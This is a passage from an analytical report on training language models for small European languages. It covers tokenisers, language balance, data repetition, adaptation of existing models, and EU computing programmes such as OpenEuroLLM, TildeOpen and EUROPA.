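Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of opt-outs by training English models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the blocked pages. Removing these pages, 8% of the text, did not visibly lower the average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which was 42.8 without them and 42.5 with them. Also removing the sites of 1,158 news publishers, a further 4% of the text, gave a score of 42.6. The models trained without the blocked pages were weaker on facts from tables and lists, and at recognising false claims written to mislead. Restoring blocked medical sites late in training improved medical knowledge.

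Fan and colleagues suggest that news articles could be left out partly because other sites repeat the same facts or republish the articles. This is probably not true of small languages. A Faroese report on an election may have no substitute, and the five news sites mentioned above supply 11% of the Faroese documents. Books and newspapers helped in the Norwegian experiment, where they added text that was not on the open web.

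Developers can also avoid much of the legal risk by choosing text according to its licence. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) collected 211 billion tokens this way for *MixtureVitae*. The safest group is works with an open licence or no copyright. Government documents and computer code from repositories with permissive licences carry slightly more risk, because some files may have the wrong licence or none. The collection also includes a large amount of synthetic text, such as mathematics exercises, generated by models with permissive licences.

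The researchers trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The largest model trained on MixtureVitae beat those trained on the other permissively licensed collections in the comparison. It matched a model trained on FineWeb-Edu and came close to one trained on DCLM, both ordinary web collections. Nemotron-CC gave the best average. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) calls MixtureVitae the first permissive collection to "match or outperform" FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, which slightly overstates its result against DCLM.

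The model trained on MixtureVitae solved 53% of the school mathematics problems, while no model trained on the other collections solved more than 6%. The synthetic exercises explain most of the difference. In a smaller test, removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics material reduced the score from 47% to 3%.

All these tests were in English. A Maltese collection built under the same rules would probably consist mainly of Wikipedia, laws and government websites, with too little ordinary writing to train a model from scratch. Synthetic mathematics could help too, but it would not supply Maltese novels and newspapers. Developers who want those have to pay for them or persuade their owners to share them.

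## Training methods that serve small languages

Two teams with the same training text and the same number of GPU hours can produce very different Latvian language models. The result depends on how they split words into tokens, how much text in each language they train on and when, and whether they start from an existing model.

### Tokenisers

A tokeniser built mostly on English might need 1.4 tokens per word in English and 2.1 in another language. Because a model writes one token at a time, a reply with the same number of words would take about 1.5 times as long to generate in the other language and cost about 1.5 times as much. The model's context, the limited number of tokens it can take into account at once, would also hold fewer words. A context of 32,000 tokens would hold about 22,900 words of English but only 15,200 of the other language, so a long contract might fit in English but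 not in translation. Pre-training would also take 1.5 times as much computing per word.

A larger vocabulary narrows the gap. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) compares EuroLLM's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with those of five other models. Mistral 7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000, needed far more tokens per word. Llama 3, whose vocabulary is almost the same size as EuroLLM's, needed fewer tokens per word in English but more in most other languages. Gemma 2, Salamandra and Teuken have vocabularies about twice as large as EuroLLM's and needed roughly as many tokens per word.

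Larger vocabularies also take up more of the model, which stores two rows of numbers for every token, one for input and one for output. These rows account for 11% of the parameters in EuroLLM-9B and 24% in OpenEuroLLM's Prelude, a model of almost the same size with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Prelude therefore has about a seventh fewer parameters left for the rest of the model. If the comparison by Martins and colleagues also holds for Prelude's languages, the extra tokens save little in return.

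The text used to train the tokeniser may matter more. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) built tokenisers for a small model covering 13 European languages, using four vocabulary sizes and four mixtures of text. The most balanced mixture was 20% English and included at least 3% of every other language. It worked well even with a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. With 128,000, the tokeniser trained on it needed fewer tokens per word than EuroLLM's in nearly every language, including English. Part of the difference arises because EuroLLM has to cover 35 languages, including Chinese and Japanese.

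Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, tried to make their tokeniser treat languages equally. They counted the tokens in professional translations of the same sentences, then adjusted each language's share of the tokeniser's training text and repeated the test until the counts were similar. They did not compare tokens per word because a single Finnish or Estonian word often means as much as several English words.

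This worked for the 17 languages the team focused on, including Latvian, Estonian and Macedonian. The team did not focus on Irish or Maltese, and included 20 million bytes of each in the tokeniser's training text of about 4.4 billion bytes. It describes this as baseline support for the two languages.

A team that adapts an existing model usually inherits its tokeniser. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a paper on Hebrew models, notes that inherited tokenisers often split common words of less-resourced languages into many pieces. For example, the team behind Latxa, a Basque model built on Meta's Llama 2, collected 1.22 billion words of text, which Llama 2's tokeniser turned into 4.17 billion tokens, or 3.4 per word. The tokeniser of the later Llama 3.1 needs about 3.5 billion, or 2.9 per word. Replacing a tokeniser is possible but awkward, because the model's parameters depend on the old tokens. *Towards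 Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) reports that the developers of a Macedonian model kept Llama 3.1's tokeniser to avoid the complexity.

### How much of each language

English, code and mathematics make up about 80% of Prelude's 10 trillion training tokens, which leaves about 2 trillion for the other 35 languages. An even split would give each language about 57 billion tokens, more than three times the Latvian text in HPLT 3.0, so reaching that amount in a small language would require repeated or translated text.

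Other public projects use less English. English made up half of EuroLLM-9B's training text for the first 3.6 trillion tokens. For the next 400 billion, the team cut it to 32.5% and gave most of the difference to other languages. For the last 40 billion, the team raised code and mathematics to 23% at the expense of the smaller languages. English still made up about 48% of the whole run, so any benefit from the cut came from its timing. Developers make ever smaller changes to the parameters towards the end of training, and later text no longer overwrites what the model has just learned. Martins and colleagues saw notable gains in the second phase, and scores on two of their three tests rose even more steeply in the third. The second phase also used better text and smaller parameter changes, so the effect of the language mix alone is unclear.

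Bergmanis and colleagues calculate that 9% of EuroLLM's training text was in European languages other than English, Russian, Turkish and the five biggest Western European languages, an average of about 16 billion tokens per language. About 60% of the training text for Teuken, a German-led model for the 24 official EU languages, was not in English, according to *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024). English makes up only 20% of TildeOpen's training text.

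Reducing the amount of English text was not enough to balance TildeOpen's training data, because German still had 18 times as much text as Latvian. The team therefore repeated text in the smaller languages up to about two and a half times.

| Language | Distinct tokens (billion) | Tokens after repetition (billion) | Times repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 | 397.4 | 1 |
| German | 176.6 | 176.6 | 1 |
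| Estonian | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.70 |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 22.9 | 2.35 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.24 |
| Maltese | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.16 |
| Irish | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.30 |

The team repeated text in medium-sized languages such as Estonian and Romanian to reach 26.1 billion tokens each, the amount it had for Swedish, though Latvian fell slightly short. The repetition cut the ratio of English to Latvian text from 41 to 17, but English still had over 600 times as much text as Irish.

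### TildeOpen's three stages

To reduce the remaining imbalance, the team changed the mix of languages during training. For the first 150 billion tokens, 7.5% of the run, it drew equally from all languages. For the next 1.35 trillion, it drew from each language in proportion to the text available, so that the model could learn from the large and varied collections in English, German and French. It returned to equal shares for the last 500 billion.

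The stages change the mix of languages in each training step. Each step updated TildeOpen's parameters using 576 passages. If the mix were in proportion to the available text, about three of these would be Latvian, and an Irish passage would appear once in 11 steps. With equal shares, each of the 34 languages would supply about 17 passages.

Equal shares are impossible for the smallest languages, however. Each language's share would be about 19 billion tokens over the two equal-share stages. Latvian has enough text for that, but supplying it would use most of that text and leave little for the long middle stage. The whole run contains only 0.6 billion tokens of Irish. The method therefore most helps languages with about as much text as Latvian or Estonian.

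Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with a preview version of EuroLLM-22B, the Spanish model ALIA-40b and Google's Gemma 2 27B. TildeOpen had trained on 2 trillion tokens, EuroLLM on 4 trillion and ALIA on 6.7 trillion. The models differed most clearly in writing. Two professional editors for each language marked the mistakes in a few thousand words of Latvian and Estonian from each of three models. In Latvian, they found fewer than one mistake per 100 words from TildeOpen, three from EuroLLM and almost ten from Gemma 2. In Estonian, TildeOpen made a little over half as many mistakes as EuroLLM. When given pairs of sentences, TildeOpen chose the grammatical one 99.0% of the time on average, compared with 96.4% for EuroLLM.

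In reading comprehension, by contrast, TildeOpen and EuroLLM both scored 84.6% in Latvian, according to *TildeOpen 30b*. On translated tests of general knowledge, TildeOpen did about as well as the other two European models and clearly worse than Gemma 2.

TildeOpen also beat EuroLLM by 66.6% to 62.5% on national school exams in nine languages, which its developers take as a sign that their model handles questions originally written in each language better. But the nine include Albanian, Macedonian and Serbian, which EuroLLM's developers did not target. In the other six, EuroLLM averaged 63.0% and TildeOpen 62.7%.

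These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the stages, because TildeOpen also differs from EuroLLM in its size, tokeniser, sources and filters. One result suggests that other factors explain much of TildeOpen's advantage. In the team's tests, TildeOpen predicted unseen text better than EuroLLM by 7.8% in the Baltic languages and 11.2% in the Romance languages, which had received far more of EuroLLM's training. If balance were the main cause, the Baltic languages should have gained more than the Romance ones. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the stages. At full size that would take another 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI, but training a model with 2 billion parameters could provide a first answer in a small fraction of that time.

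### The limits of repetition

Five billion tokens seen ten times are still 5 billion distinct tokens. A place name, a law or a rare verb form that is missing from them is still missing after the tenth pass. Repetition does help a model to learn what the text contains, but each pass adds less than the one before. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs, describe this with a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

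worth = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the number of tokens processed including repeats, and λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The table uses 5 billion distinct tokens and an assumed λ of 0.25.

| Passes | Tokens processed (billion) | Worth in fresh tokens (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 22.9 |
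| 100 | 500 | 25.0 |

With these figures, the first two and a half passes are nearly as good as new text, and the last ninety add almost nothing. The ceiling is U × (1 + 1/λ), however much computing time the team has. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about any project short of text, where more computing only adds passes over the same tokens.

Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise its training text and reproduce it word for word, which is a legal risk if the text is under copyright. Citing earlier research, Bergmanis and colleagues put the threshold for this danger at three to four repetitions and stayed below it. They then gave TildeOpen the first half of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the real endings. Of the 51 that were very similar, 36 were code or paired translations. One was an Estonian medical text that appeared several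 times in the training data because it was included in both the Estonian documents and the translations.

### What small languages gain from large ones

The other remedy for a shortage of text is transfer, in which training on one language improves a model in another. A model that has learned from English text how interest payments work needs to learn only the Latvian words to explain them in Latvian. Related languages also share vocabulary, grammar and often tokens.

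Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by training models on two languages in equal parts. They counted how many tokens such a model needed to predict the target language as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone:

transfer score = (2 × 42 billion − tokens needed) ÷ 42 billion

A model that needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, scores zero because the second language neither helped nor harmed. One that needs 63 billion scores 0.5, and one that needs more than 84 billion scores below zero. The researchers covered 38 languages, measuring 80 language pairs directly and estimating the rest. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages they examined most closely, and French for 16. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian.

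Most language pairs did not help, though. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. A Latvian team can therefore expect more from Lithuanian or English than from Greek, but text in a partner language helps less than the same amount of Latvian text. It is still useful to a team that has run out of Latvian text and could otherwise only repeat it.

Each added language also takes up some of the model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model covering four times as many languages needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training text to do equally well in all of them, and therefore 3.8 times the computing. This is almost as much computing as training separate models would take, but each language needs about a third less text, which is scarce for small languages. The estimate assumes equal amounts of text in every language,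 which no European project has achieved.

General skills transfer between languages much better than local knowledge does. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compares published models on Japanese versions of mathematics and general knowledge tests, and on questions about Japanese culture. Scores on the translated tests rose with the total amount of training in any language, while scores on the cultural questions rose with the amount of training in Japanese. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model trained on relatively little Japanese, solved 76% of the school mathematics problems in Japanese, while Sarashina2.2, a much smaller Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, solved 60%. On one set of questions about Japan, Sarashina2.2 scored 52% and the Qwen model scored 27%.

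Prelude's mix relies on the first of these effects. Its English, code and mathematics should give the model general skills that carry over to Estonian or Irish. Even trillions more tokens of this data will add little to its knowledge of Estonian municipal elections.

### Adapting an existing model

Training from scratch lets a team choose its tokeniser, text and language mix, but it takes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Continued pre-training takes an open-weight model that has already learned English, mathematics and general facts and trains it further on the new language. Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) did this for Basque in *Latxa*. They trained three sizes of Llama 2 on Leonardo for 10 billion tokens each, or about two passes over a dataset of Basque text and a smaller amount of English.

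| Model | Method | Parameters | Tokens processed | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen | From scratch, 34 languages | 30.7 billion | 2 trillion | 1.5 million (LUMI) |
| Latxa 70B | Llama 2 adapted to Basque | 70 billion | 10 billion | 30,300 (Leonardo) |
| Latxa 7B | Llama 2 adapted to Basque | 7 billion | 10 billion | 950 (Leonardo) |
| OpenEuroLLM's small models | From scratch, one language each | 2.15 billion | 100 billion | 3,000 each (LUMI) |

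One Fast Lane award would cover training all three Latxa models. Basque training raised the largest model's score from 36% to 61% on seven Basque tests where guessing gives about 31%. The smallest model's score rose only from 32% to 41%, although it was trained on the same Basque text. The larger Llama 2 model started with more knowledge, which the Basque training made usable in Basque.

An early version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained without the English text, scored 13 points lower on a Basque reading test. Continued pre-training can overwrite what a model has already learned, and mixing in some of the old material prevents this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) found the same benefit with Llama 2 7B. Its average on four Basque tests was 27.4% before adaptation, 28.8% after training on Basque alone and 34.1%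 after training on Basque and English. Careless adaptation can also make a model worse at some tasks. One Japanese adaptation of Qwen2.5 improved on cultural questions, but its score in Japanese school mathematics fell from 76% to 33%, according to Takase and Honda.

Models adapted to a small language quickly become outdated. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that, only months after the Basque-adapted Latxa 7B appeared, Llama 3.1 8B beat it without any adaptation on five of the seven Basque tests used to evaluate both models. The remedy is to repeat the adaptation on a newer model, which the Basque researchers have done more than once. *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, from their research centre, HiTZ, describes a version built on one of the latest Chinese models.

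For the second generation, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez et al., 2025) compared 18 ways of turning Llama 3.1 8B into a Basque assistant, varying the starting model and the use of Basque text, English instructions and translated Basque instructions. The evaluation combined standard tests with 12,890 choices by about 1,680 Basque speakers, who put their own questions to pairs of models and picked the better answer.

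Ordinary Basque text mattered most, raising test scores by up to 12 percentage points. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama worked better than starting from the base model, although the usual practice is to adapt the base model first and then teach it to follow instructions. The 70-billion-parameter version, adapted without any Basque instructions, came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading commercial models of 2024. This is promising for languages that have newspapers but no collections of questions and answers, as long as the instruction-tuned model is open.

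Adaptation sometimes takes a lot of compute. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* lists an award of 129,621 node hours on MareNostrum 5 from February 2026, or about 518,000 GPU hours, to scale up a new method from 8-billion-parameter to 70-billion-parameter models. That is 17 times the GPU hours used for the first Latxa 70B, and on faster chips. By contrast, the Macedonian team adapted Llama 3.1 8B on four GPUs. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Galician and Catalan adaptations that used only 340 million and 445 million tokens.

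### Which starting point wins at the same budget

Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on a single language with copies of a multilingual model trained further on the same language. The adapted models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Most official EU languages have less web text than that, and a team working on Latvian, Maltese or Basque would run out of text long before the crossover. From a fitted curve, the researchers estimate that the crossover comes later for larger models, at roughly 350 to 700 billion tokens for one with 8 billion parameters. The result depends partly on the multilingual model they started from, and a better one would presumably delay the crossover further.

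Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether adaptation saves money. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, compares scores with all the computing behind each model, including the original training of the model it started from. It finds that a modest amount of extra computing brings large gains, and concludes that continued pre-training is cost-effective. Takase and Honda find the same pattern for Japanese when they count all the computing. When they count only the computing spent on Japanese text, scores on the cultural questions follow the same trend for adapted models and those trained from scratch. They conclude that adaptation has no cost advantage, even for cultural understanding.

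The disagreement is mostly about which training to count. A given amount of Japanese training adds about the same amount of Japanese knowledge whether a team adapts an existing model or starts from scratch. But an adapted model already has general skills from its original training by Meta or Alibaba, while a new model needs trillions of tokens of English, code and mathematics to acquire them. The Japanese evidence is also fairly rough. It comes from comparing models that different companies had built in different ways, none above 32 billion parameters. The researchers estimated the Japanese share of each model's training from the languages it wrote in when left to generate freely.

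For a language with little text, adapting an existing model gives a better result than training from scratch on the same public budget. Training from scratch makes more sense for a group of languages, because the team can build a fairer tokeniser and spread the cost of training on English text across all of them. TildeOpen's low error rate in Latvian suggests that this approach can improve fluency, but nobody has yet compared it with a model of similar size adapted to Latvian with the same care.

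Small single-language models have the weakest case as products. OpenEuroLLM stopped training its 38 models at 100 billion tokens, but Longpre and colleagues found that models trained from scratch overtook adapted ones only beyond that point. Small single-language models are more useful for experiments, such as the comparison of translated and native text for MultiSynt/MT.

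## EU projects and competitions that produce models

Developers can get EU computing time for a language model in three ways. A research team can apply for hours through the scientific calls, as a physics group would. A consortium can win a grant that pays its staff and then ask EuroHPC for hours. A company can enter a competition whose main prize is time on a supercomputer.

| Project | Route | EU money | Computing time | Result by early December 2026 |
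|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | Application | None with the hours | 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER for its next stage | Models with 1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters |
| OpenEuroLLM | Grant, then strategic access | €20.65 million | Over 10 million GPU hours on four machines | Prelude, a base model with 9 billion parameters |
| TildeOpen | Large AI Grand Challenge | €250,000 | 2 million GPU hours on LUMI | A base model with 30 billion parameters |
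| EUROPA | Frontier AI Grand Challenge | None announced | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Tests on JUPITER, with release planned for 2027 |

### Research teams that apply for hours

The University of Edinburgh, one of EuroLLM's partners, announced the 22-billion-parameter model in December 2025. The other partners include Paris-Saclay University, the University of Amsterdam, the Portuguese translation company Unbabel and Naver Labs, the research arm of a South Korean internet company. The partners trained it on MareNostrum 5, as they had the two smaller models. Training progressively larger models suits this route to computing time because reviewers judge the quality of a plan, and a team that has already published a 9-billion-parameter model can make a more credible request for the hours to train a larger one.

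The team's next award is 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER, starting in 2026, through EuroHPC's Extreme Scale mode. By the formula used earlier, pre-training EuroLLM-22B on its 4 trillion tokens would take about 380,000 GPU hours on JUPITER at 40% of peak speed, so the award would cover about five such runs. The team plans to use the hours for speech, images and video. This will not directly add any Maltese or Irish text, though the speech work may help small languages if the team can use radio and television archives.

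The award does not cover salaries, so the partners have to pay their researchers from other sources. They also have to apply again for each new stage.

A German and Swedish team won far more by the same route. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied-research institute, and AI Sweden received 8.8 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5 in May 2024, to use within one year on a project called EuroLingua-GPT, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024). Fraunhofer IAIS planned to train models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, and larger ones of up to 180 billion, all from scratch. Using all the hours would have meant running about 1,000 GPUs, more than a fifth of the machine, nonstop for the year. At 40% of peak speed, the award could have covered training one 180-billion-parameter model on about 11.6 trillion tokens. Open applications can therefore bring in as much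 computing as the routes with more political backing, provided the team has its text and staff ready when the year begins.

### OpenEuroLLM's grant and allocation

OpenEuroLLM began in early 2025 with a three-year plan. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD's Finnish subsidiary Silo AI co-leads it. The 20 partners include universities, companies and the centres that run the supercomputers LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5.

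Reports of the project's funding differ. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* gives the budget as €37.4 million and at one point credits all of it to the European Commission. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, an EU service that promotes such projects, lists €20.65 million in EU funding, and the ITPro article gives nearly the same figure for the Digital Europe programme's contribution. The EU therefore pays about 55%, and the remaining €16.75 million presumably comes from national grants and the partners' own budgets. Over three years, the whole budget is about €620,000 a year for each partner, enough to pay six people at the €100,000 salary assumed earlier.

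OpenEuroLLM's grant did not include enough computing time for large models. In December 2025, an allocation made the consortium the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC centres at once. It planned to use the hours mainly to prepare its flagship models, with experiments on small models to guide the design. Magnus Sahlgren, head of language research at AI Sweden, a consortium partner, called the award "the fuel we need" in the organisation's *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* (2025). Less than three months later, coordinator Jan Hajič said the final models would need more computing time.

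The allocation covers the 32-billion-parameter model that the consortium is working on. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 4.3 million hours on Leonardo or 1.3 million on JUPITER. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens would need 13 million hours on Leonardo, more than the whole allocation, or 4.2 million on JUPITER. The size of the final model therefore depends heavily on how the hours are divided among the four machines. The hours also have to last for the rest of the project and cover trial runs, failed runs and instruction tuning.

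In March 2026 OpenEuroLLM planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters by the summer, and its timetable set the date at 31 July. It released Prelude, with 9 billion parameters, in December, more than four months late. The main run probably needed only about seven weeks, so computing time alone does not explain the delay.

Prelude is also only a base model. OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot, partly because it does not refuse harmful requests, and promises a further-trained version within weeks. Prelude is more open than most models. Anyone can download the model, earlier versions saved during training, the code, the logs and the test scores under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The training data is also public, except for the text used in the last phase of training, which the team was still preparing for release.

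### The Alliance for Language Technologies

The Alliance for Language Technologies, an EU-funded partner in OpenEuroLLM, is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets several member states set up a joint body to run digital projects. The Commission established it in 2024, with its seat in France. Its task is to bring together language data and coordinate the members' work on language technology.

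OpenEuroLLM's locations show why such a body is useful. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform lists them as Czechia, France, Spain, Italy, Finland, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway. The main national languages of these countries include only eight of the 24 official EU languages. The project has no location in Latvia, Ireland or Malta, whose languages depend most on public help.

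An alliance of governments can give countries without a research partner some influence over the project. It can also ask its members for text that web crawlers won't find, such as school materials, court rulings and the archives of public broadcasters. For Maltese, a few hundred million words of this kind would probably help more than another million GPU hours. However, the alliance cannot force private publishers to hand over their archives, and each government has its own rules on what it may share.

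### The Large AI Grand Challenge

AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, opened the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023 with the Commission and EuroHPC. The rules in AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge* limited entry to individual small or medium-sized companies, excluding consortia, universities, research centres and large companies. Unbabel, one of EuroLLM's partners, entered on its own and won.

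According to EuroCC's *Do you work with large scale AI models*, entrants had to propose a model of at least 30 billion parameters, trained from scratch, with a suitable balance between model size and amount of text. The organisers received 94 proposals and announced four winners in June 2024. Each winner's prize was €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours to use within 12 months, according to *Large AI Grand Challenge* by Cineca, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo. At the rental values estimated earlier, those hours were worth about $0.8 million on Leonardo or $1 million on LUMI, several times the cash prize.

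Two of the four winners, Unbabel and the Latvian company Tilde, specialise in languages. According to LUMI's announcement, the French company Lingua Custodia planned to work on finance and the Belgian company Textgain on hate speech. The organisers then gave a fifth prize to Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that builds models requiring less computing. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reports in *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* that Multiverse received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5. By peak speed, this was slightly more computing than each of the four main prizes, although it was less than half as many hours, because MareNostrum 5's H100 chips are about two and a half times as fast as LUMI's chips and three times as fast as Leonardo's.

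The competition's conditions did little for small languages or for openness. No rule required winners to cover any particular language, and Latvian benefited because a strong Latvian company happened to enter. Winners could either release the model under a non-commercial licence or publish their research findings, so a company could meet the conditions and keep its model private.

Tilde went further than required by releasing TildeOpen under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use as long as the company is credited. LUMI's report on the launch says that Tilde completed the model in just over a year. The main training run used about 1.5 million of the 2 million hours. At the time of the report, Tilde was already extending the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. It also wanted more time on LUMI to adapt the model for business customers, which a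 one-off prize does not cover.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission opened a second competition in February 2026 with very different entry rules. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a private company based in the EU and under EU control had to lead the project, and academic partners could join. Applicants also had to show that they had already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters and had expertise in all the official EU languages. Tilde, with a model less than a third of that size, would not have qualified.

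Only one project could win, and its model must have at least 400 billion parameters. The developers must publish the model's weights and architecture. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) states the size requirement more loosely, as computational capacity "equivalent to" 400 billion parameters, and encourages mixtures of experts.

On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. Its German partners are IAIS and IIS, two institutes of the Fraunhofer research organisation. Domyn, formerly iGenius, already had models with 355 and 263 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. It built the 263-billion-parameter model with the chipmaker NVIDIA for banks, defence companies and manufacturers (Domyn, 2026). Fraunhofer has more experience with small languages, since its researchers helped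 to build Teuken.

Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told Reuters that the company would release the model within a year and promised that it would be fully open and reproducible (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*). Full openness and reproducibility go beyond what the competition requires. Sharka also expected to sign the first agreements with governments for training data within weeks. These plans may conflict, because outsiders can't repeat the training without the data, and governments may not want to publish everything they provide.

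EU control does not rule out foreign investors. Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi and the American bank BNY. Domyn did not disclose how much money it has for the project.

### Whether EUROPA's model fits its computing time

EUROPA's prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall computing capacity for one year. The Commission has expressed it as a percentage, so the number of GPU hours has to come from the size of the machines. The simplest common unit is the H100, the type of GPU in MareNostrum 5. Judged by peak speed, LUMI's GPUs are equivalent to about 4,600 H100s and Leonardo's to about 4,300. MareNostrum 5 has 4,500 H100s, and JUPITER has about 24,000 chips of the same speed. Together that makes about 37,500:

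37,500 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 2.5% ≈ 8.2 million H100 hours

This is probably the most generous reading. If the 2.5% applies only to the EU's half of the machines, the award is about 4.1 million hours. Maintenance would reduce both figures. Leonardo's new LISA upgrade and EuroHPC's smaller machines would raise them a little, and so would Alice Recoque if it starts operating in 2027 before the award ends.

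A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, puts the EUROPA model at about 500 billion parameters. The comparison assumes 15 trillion tokens of training text, which is in line with recent practice. Domyn trained a small model, Domyn Edge, on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, and released it in October. The American company Arcee used 17 trillion for its largest model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

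The fraction of parameters active for each token matters most, and developers of recent mixture-of-experts models have often chosen about a tenth. Arcee's Trinity Mini uses 3 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. Soofi S, a German model that Fraunhofer IAIS and IIS worked on, uses 3 billion of 30 billion and trained on 27 trillion tokens, according to TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe*. EUROPA's test version on JUPITER used a smaller fraction, 32.8 billion of 952 billion, and ran at about 26% of peak speed after tuning.

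| Active parameters | Training tokens | Fraction of peak speed | H100 hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 40% | 31.6 million |
| 50 billion | 15 trillion | 40% | 3.2 million |
| 50 billion | 15 trillion | 26% | 4.9 million |
| 50 billion | 27 trillion | 26% | 8.7 million |
| 32.8 billion | 15 trillion | 26% | 3.2 million |

A model that used all 500 billion parameters for every token would need almost four times the highest estimate of the award. A mixture of experts with a tenth of its parameters active fits within 8.2 million hours, unless the team wants to train it on as much text as Soofi S was trained on. If the award is 4.1 million hours, the same model fits at 40% of peak speed but not at the 26% that the engineers have reached so far. A model with the smaller active part used in the JUPITER test would fit either way, but 4.1 million hours would leave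 less than a million for trials, restarts and instruction tuning. That may not be enough, since OpenEuroLLM's first award for trials alone was larger than Prelude's main run.

Sharka told Reuters that Europe already has enough computing to train a frontier model, because training takes much less than serving hundreds of millions of users. He is right that the public machines can train a very large model once, but competing at the frontier also means repeating the process with better data and methods every few months. By the estimate used earlier, 8.2 million hours would cost only about $10 million to rent, around 1% of the initial funding for the joint frontier laboratory that several European countries agreed on in December.

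Domyn calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever granted. That may be true, but the EuroLingua-GPT team's 8.8 million hours on H100s in 2024 exceeded even the generous estimate. Domyn may also be able to add its own computing. In *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, Trabucchi describes Colosseum, a supercomputer the company is developing with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. If EUROPA has to finish its training there, the project will depend less on the public award and more on Domyn's investors.

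### What large consortia and small teams do well

Sahlgren argued that no single organisation could match the resources needed for models of the size OpenEuroLLM plans. Tilde is a partial counterexample. This one company, from a country of fewer than two million people, trained a model with more than three times as many parameters as Prelude in just over a year, while OpenEuroLLM took about 22 months to release its first official model. But Prelude trained on five times as much text, and its main run needed about one and a half times as much computation. Tilde also trained its model entirely on a public machine. Still, a small team with one employer can quickly decide which languages to favour and when to start the run, while a consortium has to get 20 organisations with different national funders to agree.

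Large consortia are better at work that benefits developers outside the project. No company would have trained OpenEuroLLM's dozens of small test models for a single product. The consortium also lets other teams read the data collections it keeps on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, so they do not have to move and store the same text again. A team that must switch machines can start from the consortium's software.

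The two kinds of project therefore depend on each other. A Latvian company is well placed to notice that a model writes bad Latvian, and it benefits from a web collection that took a consortium years to build. Companies would have little reason to build such collections for their rivals if the EU funded only competitions, but governments would probably wait longer for finished models if it funded only consortia.

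Some organisations also take part in more than one project. Fraunhofer is in EuroLingua-GPT, OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA, AI Sweden is in the first two, and Unbabel is in EuroLLM and the Large AI Grand Challenge. This lets them carry experience from one model to the next. It also suggests that few people in Europe have trained a large model, and that a new project may draw its engineers from an existing one.

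## National programmes in Europe

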